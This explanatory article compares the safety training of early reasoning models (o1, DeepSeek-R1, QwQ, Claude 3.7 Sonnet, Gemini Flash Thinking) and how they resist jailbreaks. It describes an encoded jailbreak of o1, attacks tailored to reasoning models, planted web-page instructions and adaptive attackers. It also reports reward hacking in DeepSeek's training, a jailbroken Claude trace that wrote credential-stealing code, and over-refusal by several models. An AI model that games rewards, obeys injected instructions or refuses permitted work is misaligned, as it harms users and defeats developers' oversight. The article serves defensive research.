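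Using one reward model for both steps can also compound errors. If it misinterprets a rule, it will select fine-tuning examples that contain the mistake and later reward the model being trained for acting on it. BlueDot Impact lists this kind of error among the method's limitations. Because no people are in the training loop, OpenAI would have to catch the mistake when it tests the finished model.

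### How the method differs from earlier ones

In ordinary training with human feedback, people rate a model's responses with the developer's guidelines in mind. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model rates them by a written list of principles. In both methods, the model being trained learns from the rules only through the ratings.

Suppose the training examples include a refusal to help someone hide payments from the police and a helpful answer about keeping purchases private from advertisers. Several rules would fit both examples. The model might learn to refuse whenever a prompt mentions the police, whenever it mentions payments, or only when the user seems to be planning a crime. A jailbreak that avoids mentioning police or payments would get past the first two rules. A model taught the actual rule has less to infer from examples, although it still has to recall the rule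 and apply it correctly.

OpenAI also distinguishes its method from Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own draft before answering. Self-Refine uses extra computation at answer time, but it follows a fixed sequence of steps and doesn't draw on safety rules learned in training.

Scott Alexander, in *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, sums up the method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought". This describes its origins well but omits what OpenAI stresses most, that the model learns the text of the rules. So o1 may resist jailbreaks because it reasons, because it knows the rules, or both, and comparing it with a chat model can't show which.

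### An example from o1

OpenAI published parts of one o1 trace to illustrate the method. The user asked how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police being able to track them. To get past the model's defenses, the user encoded the request and added instructions meant to make the model comply.

o1 began by decoding the message in its trace. It then restated the request in plain words and called it "disallowed or borderline disallowed", so at this point it hadn't made up its mind. Next it turned to OpenAI's policy. Running such a website might be legal, it reasoned, but wanting to hide from the police suggested a crime, and the policy forbids helping people break the law. Finally, it considered the instructions that came with the request, concluded that the user was trying to trick it into ignoring the policy, and refused in one short sentence.

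Encoding a harmful request works as a jailbreak when the model can decode it but has learned to refuse only requests in plain language. o1 could decode the request and then apply the rules before answering, while a chat model has to do both as it writes its answer.

OpenAI chose the example, so it shows what o1 can do but not how often. It is also weak evidence about why o1 refused. Guan and colleagues hope their method will make models "right for the right reasons", but fine-tuning had taught o1 to write traces that discuss policy, so it might write one even if something else determined the answer. BlueDot Impact also notes that models sometimes use a trace to justify a decision they have already made.

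### What the tests showed

The table below combines safety results from OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1-preview and its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), which compares o1 with two chat models, GPT-4o and the newer and much larger GPT-4.5. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-4o (Sept. 2024) | o1-preview (Sept. 2024) | GPT-4o (Feb. 2025) | o1 (Feb. 2025) | GPT-4.5 (Feb. 2025) |
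|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Harder harmful requests | 0.714 | 0.934 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Toxic conversations with real users | 0.945 | 0.971 | 0.945 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| StrongREJECT (goodness@0.1) | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful (XSTest) | 0.924 | 0.976 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

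The StrongREJECT row shows by far the largest gain. Goodness@0.1 counts only the jailbreaks that work best on each question, so o1's score of 0.87 means that even these usually failed. o1 fell 0.13 short of a perfect score, about a fifth of GPT-4o's shortfall of 0.63. The ratio was almost the same for o1-preview in September. If OpenAI used all 313 StrongREJECT questions, sampling error is at most about 0.05 either way, much smaller than the 0.50 gap between GPT-4o and o1.

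On standard harmful requests, o1 had almost no room to improve on GPT-4o, which already responded safely to 98% or 99% of them. On a harder set, which OpenAI describes as jailbreaks and edge cases, the share of safe responses rose from 71.4% for GPT-4o to 93.4% for o1-preview. The improvement varied by subject. Safe responses rose from 48% to 95% for exploitative sexual content and from 69% to 96% for advice about nonviolent wrongdoing, but only from 85% to 90% for severe harassment.

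o1 did not achieve this by refusing everything that looked suspicious, since it answered slightly more of the harmless XSTest prompts than GPT-4o did.

OpenAI also plotted StrongREJECT scores against XSTest scores for o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reported that the o1 models had a better combination of the two than any of their rivals. o1 or its preview also resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o in the tests by DeepSeek and Cisco.

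#### A moving baseline

GPT-4o's scores changed a great deal between the September and February results. On jailbreaks written by people, o1-preview led GPT-4o by 19 points in September, but o1 and GPT-4o were level in February. GPT-4o's StrongREJECT score rose from 0.22 to 0.37.

OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o, and the *o3-mini System Card* (2025) warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models. OpenAI may also have changed some of the test sets. If the human-written jailbreaks stayed the same, GPT-4o, a chat model, caught up with o1 on them without learning to reason about policy. OpenAI could, for example, have trained it on similar attacks. GPT-4o remained far behind o1 on StrongREJECT.

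OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* gives o3 a StrongREJECT score of 0.97, ten points above o1's earlier score. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had switched from goodness@0.1 to the plain share of safe responses. It described o3 and o4-mini as roughly on par with o1.

### Attacks made for reasoning models

StrongREJECT's jailbreaks predate o1, so o1's score measures how well it resists attacks that nobody had adapted to it. An attacker who knows that o1 reasons about policy can try to mislead that reasoning.

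OpenAI was aware of the problem. Zaremba and colleagues designed new attacks for reasoning models and found some settings in which extra thinking did not help. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI also scored its models on two sets of attacks that testers had developed against newer systems. One set targeted o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI also trained with deliberative alignment. The other targeted deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports.

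In January 2025, OpenAI also tested a nearly finished o3-mini against live attackers on Gray Swan's public jailbreaking site. An attack counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the response and a second program rated it harmful or complete enough to act on.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1-mini | o3-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, goodness@0.1 (higher is better) | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
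| Attacks made for o3-mini, share of safe responses | 50% | 51% | – | 26% | 63% |
| Attacks made for deep research, share of safe responses | 40% | 46% | – | 61% | 68% |
| Live attackers, average success rate (lower is better) | 4.0% | – | 3.7% | 3.6% | 1.9% |

o1 beat GPT-4o in every row, but by less on the newer attacks. Its failure rate was about half of GPT-4o's with live attackers and on the deep research collection. On the attacks made for o3-mini it was 37%, compared with GPT-4o's 50%, which is only about a quarter lower. StrongREJECT uses a different kind of score, so these ratios are only roughly comparable with the fivefold difference there, but o1's advantage does seem to shrink when the attacks are new.

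o1-mini scored almost twice as high as GPT-4o on StrongREJECT, yet live attackers succeeded against the two models about equally often. Anyone relying on StrongREJECT alone would have expected o1-mini to resist those attackers much better.

Testers built that collection from attacks on o3-mini, so the model's low score of 26% was to be expected, as OpenAI points out. The score is therefore not evidence that o3-mini was less safe than GPT-4o. The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o is fairer because neither was the target, but an attack that works on o3-mini may be more likely to work on o1, which had similar training, than on GPT-4o. The 63% may therefore be a better guide to how o1 would do against attackers who had studied reasoning models.

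OpenAI's human testers also judged o1 safer than GPT-4o. For the o3-mini card, they wrote prompts that they expected to produce harmful responses and compared anonymous replies from GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI kept only the conversations in which at least one reply seemed unsafe. The testers who wrote the prompts rated o1 safer in about 72% of its match-ups with GPT-4o, and other testers and an outside labeling company did so in about 82%. o1 refused 63.5% of the queries, compared with 34.2% for GPT-4o, but OpenAI notes that some of the queries did not deserve a refusal, so o1's higher refusal rate is not entirely a gain.

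### How much of the gain came from deliberative alignment?

o1 differs from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in much more than its safety training. It reasons before answering, and it also had other protections. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI lists several that it introduced with its reasoning models, including the removal of dangerous material from the pretraining data, new safety data and closer monitoring for misuse. It also mentions moderation models for "the most egregious content". Any of these could have contributed to o1's scores.

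General progress at OpenAI is unlikely to explain o1's lead, because GPT-4.5, a more recent chat model than GPT-4o, scored about the same on StrongREJECT (0.34). GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, and its training included supervised fine-tuning and human feedback similar to GPT-4o's.

o1-mini points to a limit on what the method can do. OpenAI says that it used deliberative alignment for its o-series models, the family that includes both o1 and o1-mini, but o1-mini scored 0.72 on StrongREJECT and o1 scored 0.87. The difference is too large to be chance if OpenAI used the full set of questions. One possible reason is that a smaller model recalls the rules less accurately or reasons about them less well.

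Another test suggests that o1's knowledge of OpenAI's content policies does not fully explain its resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI told each model to act as a math tutor and not to give away the answer to a problem, then had users try to trick the model into revealing it. OpenAI reports that o1 kept the answer back 95% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4.5 and 33% for GPT-4o. Content policies don't help here, because the answer to a math problem is harmless. OpenAI separately trains its models to put a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, and that training, the ability to reason, or both may explain o1's lead. The GPT-4o figure is uncertain, because OpenAI had reported it as 62% in the o3-mini system card less than a month earlier.

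The best way to isolate the effect of deliberative alignment is an ablation, in which versions of the same model are trained with one part of the method left out. Because the versions share a base model and the same ability to reason, differences between them must come from the training. Guan and colleagues conclude from their ablations that fine-tuning on policy-based traces gives the model a strong starting tendency to reason safely, and that reinforcement learning then refines this reasoning. They also found that the method generalized well to safety scenarios unlike those in the training data, as one would expect if the model had learned rules instead of memorizing examples.

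These results are much better evidence for the method than o1's lead over Claude or Gemini. They show that both stages matter for a model that can already reason. But they don't compare the method with an equal amount of conventional refusal training on the same model, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the text of the rules. They also don't isolate the effect of reasoning, and Zaremba and colleagues found that longer thinking often made o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack without any change in training.

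OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty with models it already has. To test for dangerous capabilities, it keeps "pre-mitigation" versions of its reasoning models, which it trains to be helpful and not to refuse. The o3-mini card reports capability results for one of these versions, but its jailbreak table includes only released models. A StrongREJECT score for the pre-mitigation version would show how much of o3-mini's 0.73 came from safety training.

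Researchers outside OpenAI have tested deliberative alignment on open-weight models. *STAIR* (2025) reports that it improved a distilled R1 model's StrongREJECT score under one automated attack from 0.30 to 0.58, but improved the score of another open model, OpenO1, only from 0.34 to 0.38. The method can therefore help models other than o1, but how much it helps depends heavily on the model. The starting model may also limit the result because of its own unsafe behavior, since *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behavior in models trained with this method back to the base model.

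## What safety training did DeepSeek-R1 and the other models receive?

OpenAI taught o1 the text of its safety rules. No other developer of an early reasoning model reports doing this, and most published little about what they did instead, though DeepSeek published more than the rest. *DeepSeek-R1* describes each stage of training, and a later, much longer version of the paper adds the amounts of data and the reward formulas. The only safety training DeepSeek describes for R1 came at the very end and was small compared with the training in mathematics and code.

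### How DeepSeek built R1

R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had trained only to predict text. It did not start from the chat model DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base, so it did not inherit that model's ability to refuse. R1 had to learn to refuse in its own training, which had four stages.

| Stage | Data | What DeepSeek rewarded or had the model imitate | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
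| 1. Starting set | Thousands of solved problems with readable traces | Conversational reasoning | None reported |
| 2. First reinforcement learning | Mathematics, coding, science and logic problems | Correct answers in a consistent language | None reported |
| 3. Fine-tuning | 804,745 examples, 177,812 of them general | Correct reasoning and good general responses | Amount not reported |
| 4. Second reinforcement learning | Reasoning problems, plus general questions near the end | Correctness, then also helpfulness and safety | 12,000 questions available |

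DeepSeek designed the starting set to make R1's traces pleasant to read. It had its experimental model R1-Zero solve thousands of problems and kept the solutions that were correct and legible. Annotators rewrote some of the traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek calls the motive "primarily product-driven", since users like reasoning written in the first person.

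In the first round of reinforcement learning, the reward had two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{rule}} + R_{\text{language}}.$$

The rule-based part of the reward checks the answer and the format. The language part is the share of words in the trace in the intended language, which discourages the model from mixing Chinese and English. The tasks DeepSeek lists for this kind of training give a model little reason to refuse. They are 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and 8,000 bugs to fix.

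DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on new data. This included about 600,000 reasoning examples generated by the model from the second stage, with only correct answers kept. The first round of reinforcement learning therefore shaped the final R1 through these examples, not by directly changing its weights.

The general examples in the third stage cover writing, factual questions, role-playing, translation and similar tasks. They make up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the text, because general examples average 1,420 tokens and mathematics examples average 6,094. DeepSeek took some of the general examples from V3's fine-tuning data, which may well contain refusals, but it does not list safety as a category or report how many refusals it kept.

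For some general tasks, DeepSeek prompted V3 to write a trace before the answer. It wanted each trace to begin with an analysis of who the user was and what they needed, including unstated needs. DeepSeek does not mention asking V3 to consider whether a request was harmful. But OpenAI's fine-tuning examples for o1 contained traces that applied safety rules to the request.

### Where safety enters the reward

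In the fourth stage, the formula gained a term for general questions:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}.$$

The reasoning term is the same rule-based reward as before. The general term adds a format check to a score from a reward model. DeepSeek trained two such models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and sorted every general question into one set or the other. If $x$ is the question, $c$ the trace and $y$ the final answer, the reward model's contribution is

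$$R_{\text{model}} =
\begin{cases}
h(x, y) & \text{for a helpfulness question,} \\
s(x, c, y) & \text{for a safety question.}
\end{cases}$$

The helpfulness model $h$ scores only the final answer. It learned from 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. The instructions given to V3 listed helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and creativity, but not safety.

The safety reward model $s$ scores the trace and the answer together. DeepSeek trained it on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe under guidelines written in advance, then trained R1 on a separate set of 12,000 safety questions. R1 learned about the guidelines only through the scores, much as a chat model learns from human ratings.

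Separating the helpfulness questions from the safety questions has a possible drawback. The helpfulness set includes role-playing and creative writing, which are also common disguises for harmful requests. If a harmful request ended up in that set, the reward would have favored a useful answer without scoring its safety. DeepSeek does not report how carefully it screened the helpfulness questions.

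Scoring the reasoning trace makes sense when users can read it, although OpenAI avoided doing so for o1. R1's traces were still a weak point in DeepSeek's own HarmBench test, even though scoring them should have made them safer. Training with the safety reward may have been too short to change the traces, or a single score for the whole response may have given R1 too little information about which part was unsafe.

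#### How a score changes the model

For each question, R1 wrote 16 responses. DeepSeek's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares the responses to the same question with each other. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 12 of the 16 responses to a harmful request are safe and score 1, while the other four score 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each safe response has an advantage of 0.58 and each unsafe one −1.73. Training therefore pushes the model away from each unsafe response more strongly than toward each safe one.

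If all 16 responses had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. The most useful safety questions are therefore the ones it answers safely only some of the time. A model that already refuses plainly worded harmful requests would learn more from jailbroken ones.

DeepSeek does not say whether the 12,000 safety questions included jailbreaks. If they did not, R1 probably learned little from them about resisting jailbreaks, as AI2's experiment with Llama 2 suggests. That would help explain why jailbreaks raised R1's unsafe rate so much in DeepSeek's test, but there could be other causes.

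### How much safety training was that?

The second round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general questions and preference rewards only in the last 400. In the first round, each step contained 32 questions. DeepSeek kept most of the first round's settings for the second and does not mention a new batch size. If the batch size stayed the same, the most general questions R1 could have seen is

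$$400 \times 32 = 12{,}800.$$

This limit applies to helpfulness and safety questions together. It is probably too high, since the last 400 steps likely also included reasoning problems.

DeepSeek does not report the mix of questions it used, so the number about safety can only be estimated. It had 66,000 helpfulness questions and 12,000 safety questions. If it drew from them in proportion and left out reasoning problems, about 15% of the 12,800 questions, or roughly 2,000, would have concerned safety. With 16 responses to each, the safety model would have scored about 32,000 responses. If DeepSeek also included its 80,000 or so reasoning problems in proportion, the number of safety questions would fall to about 1,000. It could also have used all 12,000 safety questions and almost nothing else.

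Even the highest of these figures is much smaller than the 627,000 reasoning examples in the fine-tuning data, but a few hundred steps can change a model's behavior a lot. The last stage raised R1's score from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge model compares responses, and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, a similar test. R1's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose by less than two points.

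Most of the gain on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard probably came from the helpfulness reward, which R1 received only in those 400 steps. Part of the ArenaHard gain may have come from training for the test, because V3 had compared responses using ArenaHard's style of instructions. Still, the gains were large enough that the short duration alone can't show that R1's safety training was ineffective.

DeepSeek could settle this by publishing safety scores from before and after the last stage of training. Its paper reports scores on 20 benchmarks for five versions of the model, from R1-Zero to the final R1, but none of the benchmarks measures safety.

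R1 scored 63.7 on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 68.0 for V3. DeepSeek attributed the lower score mainly to R1 refusing to answer some questions after safety training, and estimated that it would otherwise have scored above 70. The safety reward therefore made R1 refuse more often, at least on some factual questions in Chinese. Refusing such questions is very different from resisting a jailbreak, and may be a sign that some of the training encouraged the wrong kind of caution.

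### Why DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps

DeepSeek reports that longer training with preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores without doing what the developer wants. A reward model only approximates human judgment. If it scores some feature of a response too highly, such as a confident tone, training will increase that feature whether or not the response gets better.

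In one training run with the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek saw the reward keep rising while performance fell on Codeforces, a programming competition site whose problems have objectively checkable answers. DeepSeek had expected this kind of trouble. It used no reward models for R1-Zero and limited training with them to hundreds of steps for R1.

Reward hacking is a good reason to limit the helpfulness reward but a weaker reason to limit safety training, because DeepSeek reports it only for the helpfulness model. The safety reward stopped at the same point because both rewards were used in the same part of training. A model could also exploit a safety reward, most simply by refusing everything, but DeepSeek does not describe a run in which that happened or one that continued with the safety reward alone.

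The decision also reflects DeepSeek's priorities, since R1's main selling point was its reasoning and the evidence of reward hacking was a loss of programming ability. OpenAI also used a model-based reward in o1's safety training, but it gave the reward model the relevant rules along with the response. DeepSeek's safety reward model had to learn what counts as safe from labeled examples, which may make it easier to exploit on unfamiliar requests.

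### Did R1 lack "extensive safety training"?

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, calls the model's harmful responses unsurprising because R1 "has not undergone extensive safety training". Many commentators on R1 make the same point, and some say it had no safety training at all.

DeepSeek-R1 did receive safety training. The first version of DeepSeek's paper, from January 2025, described the second round of reinforcement learning as a way to make R1 more helpful and harmless, with the harmlessness check covering the reasoning trace as well as the answer. It also mentioned R1's refusals on Chinese SimpleQA. But it gave no figures for the safety data, the length of the safety training or the batch size, and it included no safety tests.

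When *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* came out in April 2025, DeepSeek's paper showed that R1 had some safety training but not how much. The figures DeepSeek published later support the milder claim that R1's safety training was not extensive compared with the rest of its training. The last 400 steps used at most 12,800 questions, most of them probably about helpfulness. A large share of the 177,812 general examples in the fine-tuning stage could also be refusals, but the categories DeepSeek lists make this unlikely.

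#### The distilled models received less

DeepSeek fine-tuned the six distilled models on the same 804,745 examples but did not follow this with reinforcement learning, so none of them trained with the safety reward. The reasoning examples came from the model at the end of the second stage, before DeepSeek had used any safety reward.

The distilled models did not get R1's safety training, so their refusals could come only from the general examples or from what the starting model already knew. This fits the results on StrongREJECT's plain questions, where all six scored far below R1. The best of them, R1-70B, was the only one that started from a model with chat training, but it was also the largest, so its lead could be due to size.

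### What Alibaba published about QwQ

Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview with almost no description of its training. The metadata lists Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model, as the starting point, but the family tree on the model's page shows only Qwen2.5-32B, the base model on which the chat model was built. If the metadata is right, QwQ-32B-Preview already had chat training when its reasoning training began, whereas R1 had none.

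Qwen revised its safety warning for QwQ-32B-Preview several times in the first days after release. On November 27, 2024, it first wrote that the safety measures needed "further enhancement" and that it had optimized the model only for reasoning tasks such as code and mathematics. Later that day, Qwen replaced this with a longer warning that described the safety measures as basic and acknowledged that the model might be vulnerable to adversarial prompts. The later model card, Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview*, keeps only a short statement that the model needs enhanced safety measures.

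None of these versions describes the basic measures. The first wording suggests that Qwen did little or no safety training specifically for reasoning, so most of the model's refusals probably came from its starting model. The model's near-perfect score on StrongREJECT's plain questions would be surprising for a model trained only on code and mathematics.

Qwen's sample code also gives the model a system prompt that calls it "a helpful and harmless assistant". A tester who omits this prompt may be testing a slightly less cautious setup than Qwen recommends.

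Alibaba released QwQ-32B in March 2025 and described its training in more detail. The starting model was Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba, 2025). According to VentureBeat, the model then went through two phases of reinforcement learning. In the first, a program checked its answers to mathematics problems and a server ran its code to see whether it worked. In the second, the Qwen team used a general reward model and rule-based checks to improve instruction following, agreement with human preferences and performance as an agent.

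This order resembles R1's, with reasoning first and general behavior later. Qwen kept the second phase to a small number of steps and emphasized that mathematics and coding scores did not drop much. It does not mention safety as a goal of either phase. Agreement with human preferences could include refusing harmful requests, if the people or models that supplied the preferences valued refusals, but Qwen doesn't specify which responses its reward model scored highly.

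Qwen's model card for *QwQ-32B* has no safety section and drops the preview's warning. Its sample code also drops the "harmless" system prompt. Because the card reports no safety tests and describes no new safety training, the missing warning is not evidence that the model had become safer.

### How Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes two parts of the model's safety training. One is Constitutional AI, which uses written principles drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The other is a newer method for reducing unnecessary refusals without allowing more harmful answers.

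For the newer method, Anthropic wrote prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful and had Claude models respond to each in several ways. Automatic classifiers then rated whether each response was a refusal, whether it broke Anthropic's policies and how helpful it was. Anthropic turned the ratings into preferences between pairs of responses with two rules:

1. If at least one response breaks a policy, prefer the one that breaks it least.
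2. If neither does, prefer the more helpful response that refuses less.

Under Anthropic's rules, safety comes first and helpfulness decides only between acceptable responses, so a careful, useful answer ranks above a flat refusal. This fits DeepSeek's jailbreak test, in which Claude often gave a safe answer where o1 usually refused. DeepSeek scored R1's response to each general question for either helpfulness or safety, so R1's reward did not rank one above the other.

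Anthropic tested the effect on its own harmful and borderline prompts, using a set separate from the training data. Thinking was off.

| Response | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and within policy | 24.7% | 35.6% |
| Appropriate refusal | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Unnecessary refusal | 22.8% | 12.5% |
| Policy violation | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Unnecessary refusals fell by 45%, and helpful answers replaced almost all of them. Policy violations tripled but remained rare. The test probably makes the new model look slightly better than it is, because Anthropic used classifiers for refusals and policy violations both to create the preferences and to grade the results. Across Anthropic's internal harm tests, unnecessary refusals fell less with thinking on, by 31%. Anthropic does not present these as jailbreak tests, so the low violation rates are not comparable with attack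 success rates from other suites.

Testing also found that an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more willing than previous models to answer ambiguous questions about children. Anthropic judged that this did not greatly increase the risk of real harm, but it fell short of the company's standards, so the fine-tuning team corrected it in later versions before release.

#### Claude's trace

Anthropic used reinforcement learning to teach Claude to think at length. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains that the company did not apply its usual character training to the reasoning trace, because it wanted the model to have as much freedom as possible in reaching an answer.

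Character training shapes tone and personality, so this doesn't show whether a safety reward covered the trace. The system card doesn't show it either, because it doesn't specify what the preference model received as input. It does note that training on final answers could affect the trace indirectly, even if no reward applies to the trace itself.

Anthropic found policy violations less often in Claude's traces than in its final answers. R1's traces were a larger problem in tests by DeepSeek and by Jiang and colleagues, though those tests used different prompts and judges.

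Anthropic also filters the trace. A classifier checks it as Claude writes, and if the content looks harmful, the service hides the rest from the user. The system card gives the example of a jailbroken request for code to steal login data from a website's visitors. In the trace, Claude considered whether the request was legitimate, decided that it was educational and wrote the code, which the filter then hid. In o1's published trace, the model also reasoned about safety, but it worked through OpenAI's policy and refused.

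### What Google published about Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking

Google published less about its first reasoning model than DeepSeek or Anthropic did about theirs. Google's *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app* describes Flash Thinking as built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and trained to break prompts into steps, but does not explain how Google taught the model to reason.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) lists safety measures including filtered training data, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with feedback from people and critic models, and safety filters around the product. But it does not mention Flash Thinking, whose first version came out about four months before the card's release in April 2025. In a later report, Google calls Gemini 2.0 Flash a "non-thinking model".

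The card's safety results therefore describe a chat model. On Google's automated test of text responses, Gemini 2.0 Flash's violation rate was one percentage point lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Google named excessive refusals and a preachy tone as the model's main safety limitations. Flash Thinking may have inherited these traits, but reasoning training could have changed them, and Google published no comparison.

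Google DeepMind's current index, *Model cards*, has no card for Flash Thinking, though one could have existed on the site where Google once hosted its cards. According to the index, Gemini 2.0 Pro, a model from the same period, has no card because Google released it only as an experiment. Flash Thinking was also experimental, which may be why it has no card.

### The training choices compared

Gaps in the published record limit what anyone can conclude from the models' scores. For o1, R1 and Claude, the developers describe a specific safety method that a researcher could test on another model. For QwQ and Flash Thinking, it isn't clear from public information whether safety training even continued after the model learned to reason. In the table, "not reported" means the developer has not described the practice, though it may still have used it.

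| Model | Starting model | Taught the text of the rules? | Trained on traces with safety reasoning? | What the safety reward sees | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | A helpful-only reasoning model | Yes | Yes | The answer and the rules during reinforcement learning, but not the trace | The pretrained model underneath; any filter in outside tests |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Not reported | Not reported | Trace and answer | Number of refusals in fine-tuning; share of safety questions; whether they included jailbreaks |
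| R1 distilled models | Five Qwen and Llama models without chat training, one Llama model with it | Not reported | Not reported | No safety reward | Number of refusals in the fine-tuning data |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, according to its metadata | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Nearly all of the training |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Not reported | Not reported | A general reward model; its inputs are not reported | Whether the reward model covers safety |
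| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not reported | Written principles guide the ratings | Not reported, though a published trace contains some | The answer; whether also the trace is not reported | Amount of safety data; treatment of the trace |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | All safety training after Gemini 2.0 Flash |

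## Does longer thinking make a model harder to jailbreak?

The first reasoning models differ so much in their training that comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of thinking. A better test is to change how long one model thinks and leave its training alone. OpenAI did this with o1-preview and o1-mini and found that longer thinking usually made them harder to attack. Jiang and colleagues did it with the six distilled R1 models, which were safest when they did not think at all. The two results are compatible because thinking seems to help a model apply rules from its training or its prompt, but a model with little safety training can also reason its way to a harmful answer.

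### OpenAI's tests of o1-preview and o1-mini

Zaremba and colleagues ran the two models at different levels of reasoning effort, using the same setting that improves the models' answers to ordinary problems. They did not train the models on the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect, so differences between the levels should come from how long the models think.

The main jailbreak test combined 60 StrongREJECT questions that OpenAI's policies forbid the models to answer with each of 35 published jailbreaks. Goodness@0.1, which measures safety against the most effective 10% of jailbreaks for each question, rose almost steadily with thinking time, so the improvement was not limited to weak attacks. However, all the attacks were static, meaning they did not adapt to the model's responses.

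In a second test, 40 red-teamers, people who test a model by attacking it, tried to get o1-preview to break OpenAI's rules on erotic content, illicit behavior, extremism and self-harm. The model ran at five levels of thinking, and the red-teamers didn't know which level they were attacking. They collected 20 successful prompts for each level. OpenAI then tried every prompt at the other four levels, which added 80 prompts per level.

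| | Level 1 (least thinking) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of attacks made for other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed on average about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. These averages are imprecise because each level had only 20 successes. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of working, the margin of error would be about plus or minus five attempts at level 1 and ten at level 5. The difference between levels 1 and 5 is therefore probably real, but the results for the middle levels are too imprecise to show whether the improvement was gradual.

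Another problem is that the figures in the bottom row come from different sets of prompts. At level 1, o1-preview faced prompts that had jailbroken it when it thought for longer, while at level 5 it faced only prompts that had jailbroken it when it thought less. The prompts from the higher levels may have been stronger, which would explain part of the fall from 36% to 19%.

Longer thinking made attacks harder but did not stop them. Even at the highest level of thinking, a skilled attacker succeeded about once in every 23 attempts.

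Longer thinking helped most when the correct behavior was unambiguous. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt, which the attacker used to try to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another set, the attacker planted instructions in a web page that the model was reading. In most of these tests, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero as thinking time grew. None of the tests involved a harmful request, so they measure how well a model follows a clear rule under attack, which is only part of resisting a jailbreak.

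### Where more thinking did not help

Zaremba and colleagues also used a smaller reasoning model as an adaptive attacker. For each StrongREJECT question, it had up to 25 attempts to get relevant information out of the model under test. After each failure, it received a description of the response and revised its approach. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, at every level of thinking.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the judge and OpenAI's policies. Many of the questions are about information that has both harmful and harmless uses. Early on, the attacker usually tried removing the harmful intent from the request, and OpenAI's policies may allow a model to answer what is left. But the judge compared the answer with the original harmful question and counted it as a success for the attacker.

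This explanation is plausible but only partly reassuring, and OpenAI does not report how many of the successes it accounts for. If the answers were useless for the original purpose, the judge was wrong. If they were useful, the attacker had found a gap in the policy, which more thinking can't close because even a model that followed the policy perfectly would have helped. A static attack that uses very long prompts gave a similar result. It worked less than 5% of the time on the original questions but up to 25% of the time on a reworded version, where longer thinking did not clearly help. The researchers read those responses and found many of them hard to classify as harmful or harmless.

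Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data.
2. Safety rules exist that specify what it may do and how to resolve conflicts.
3. It knows those rules, because they are in the prompt, because it has memorized them, or because it can label prompts and responses according to them.
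4. It can apply the rules to particular cases, including cases unlike any in its training.

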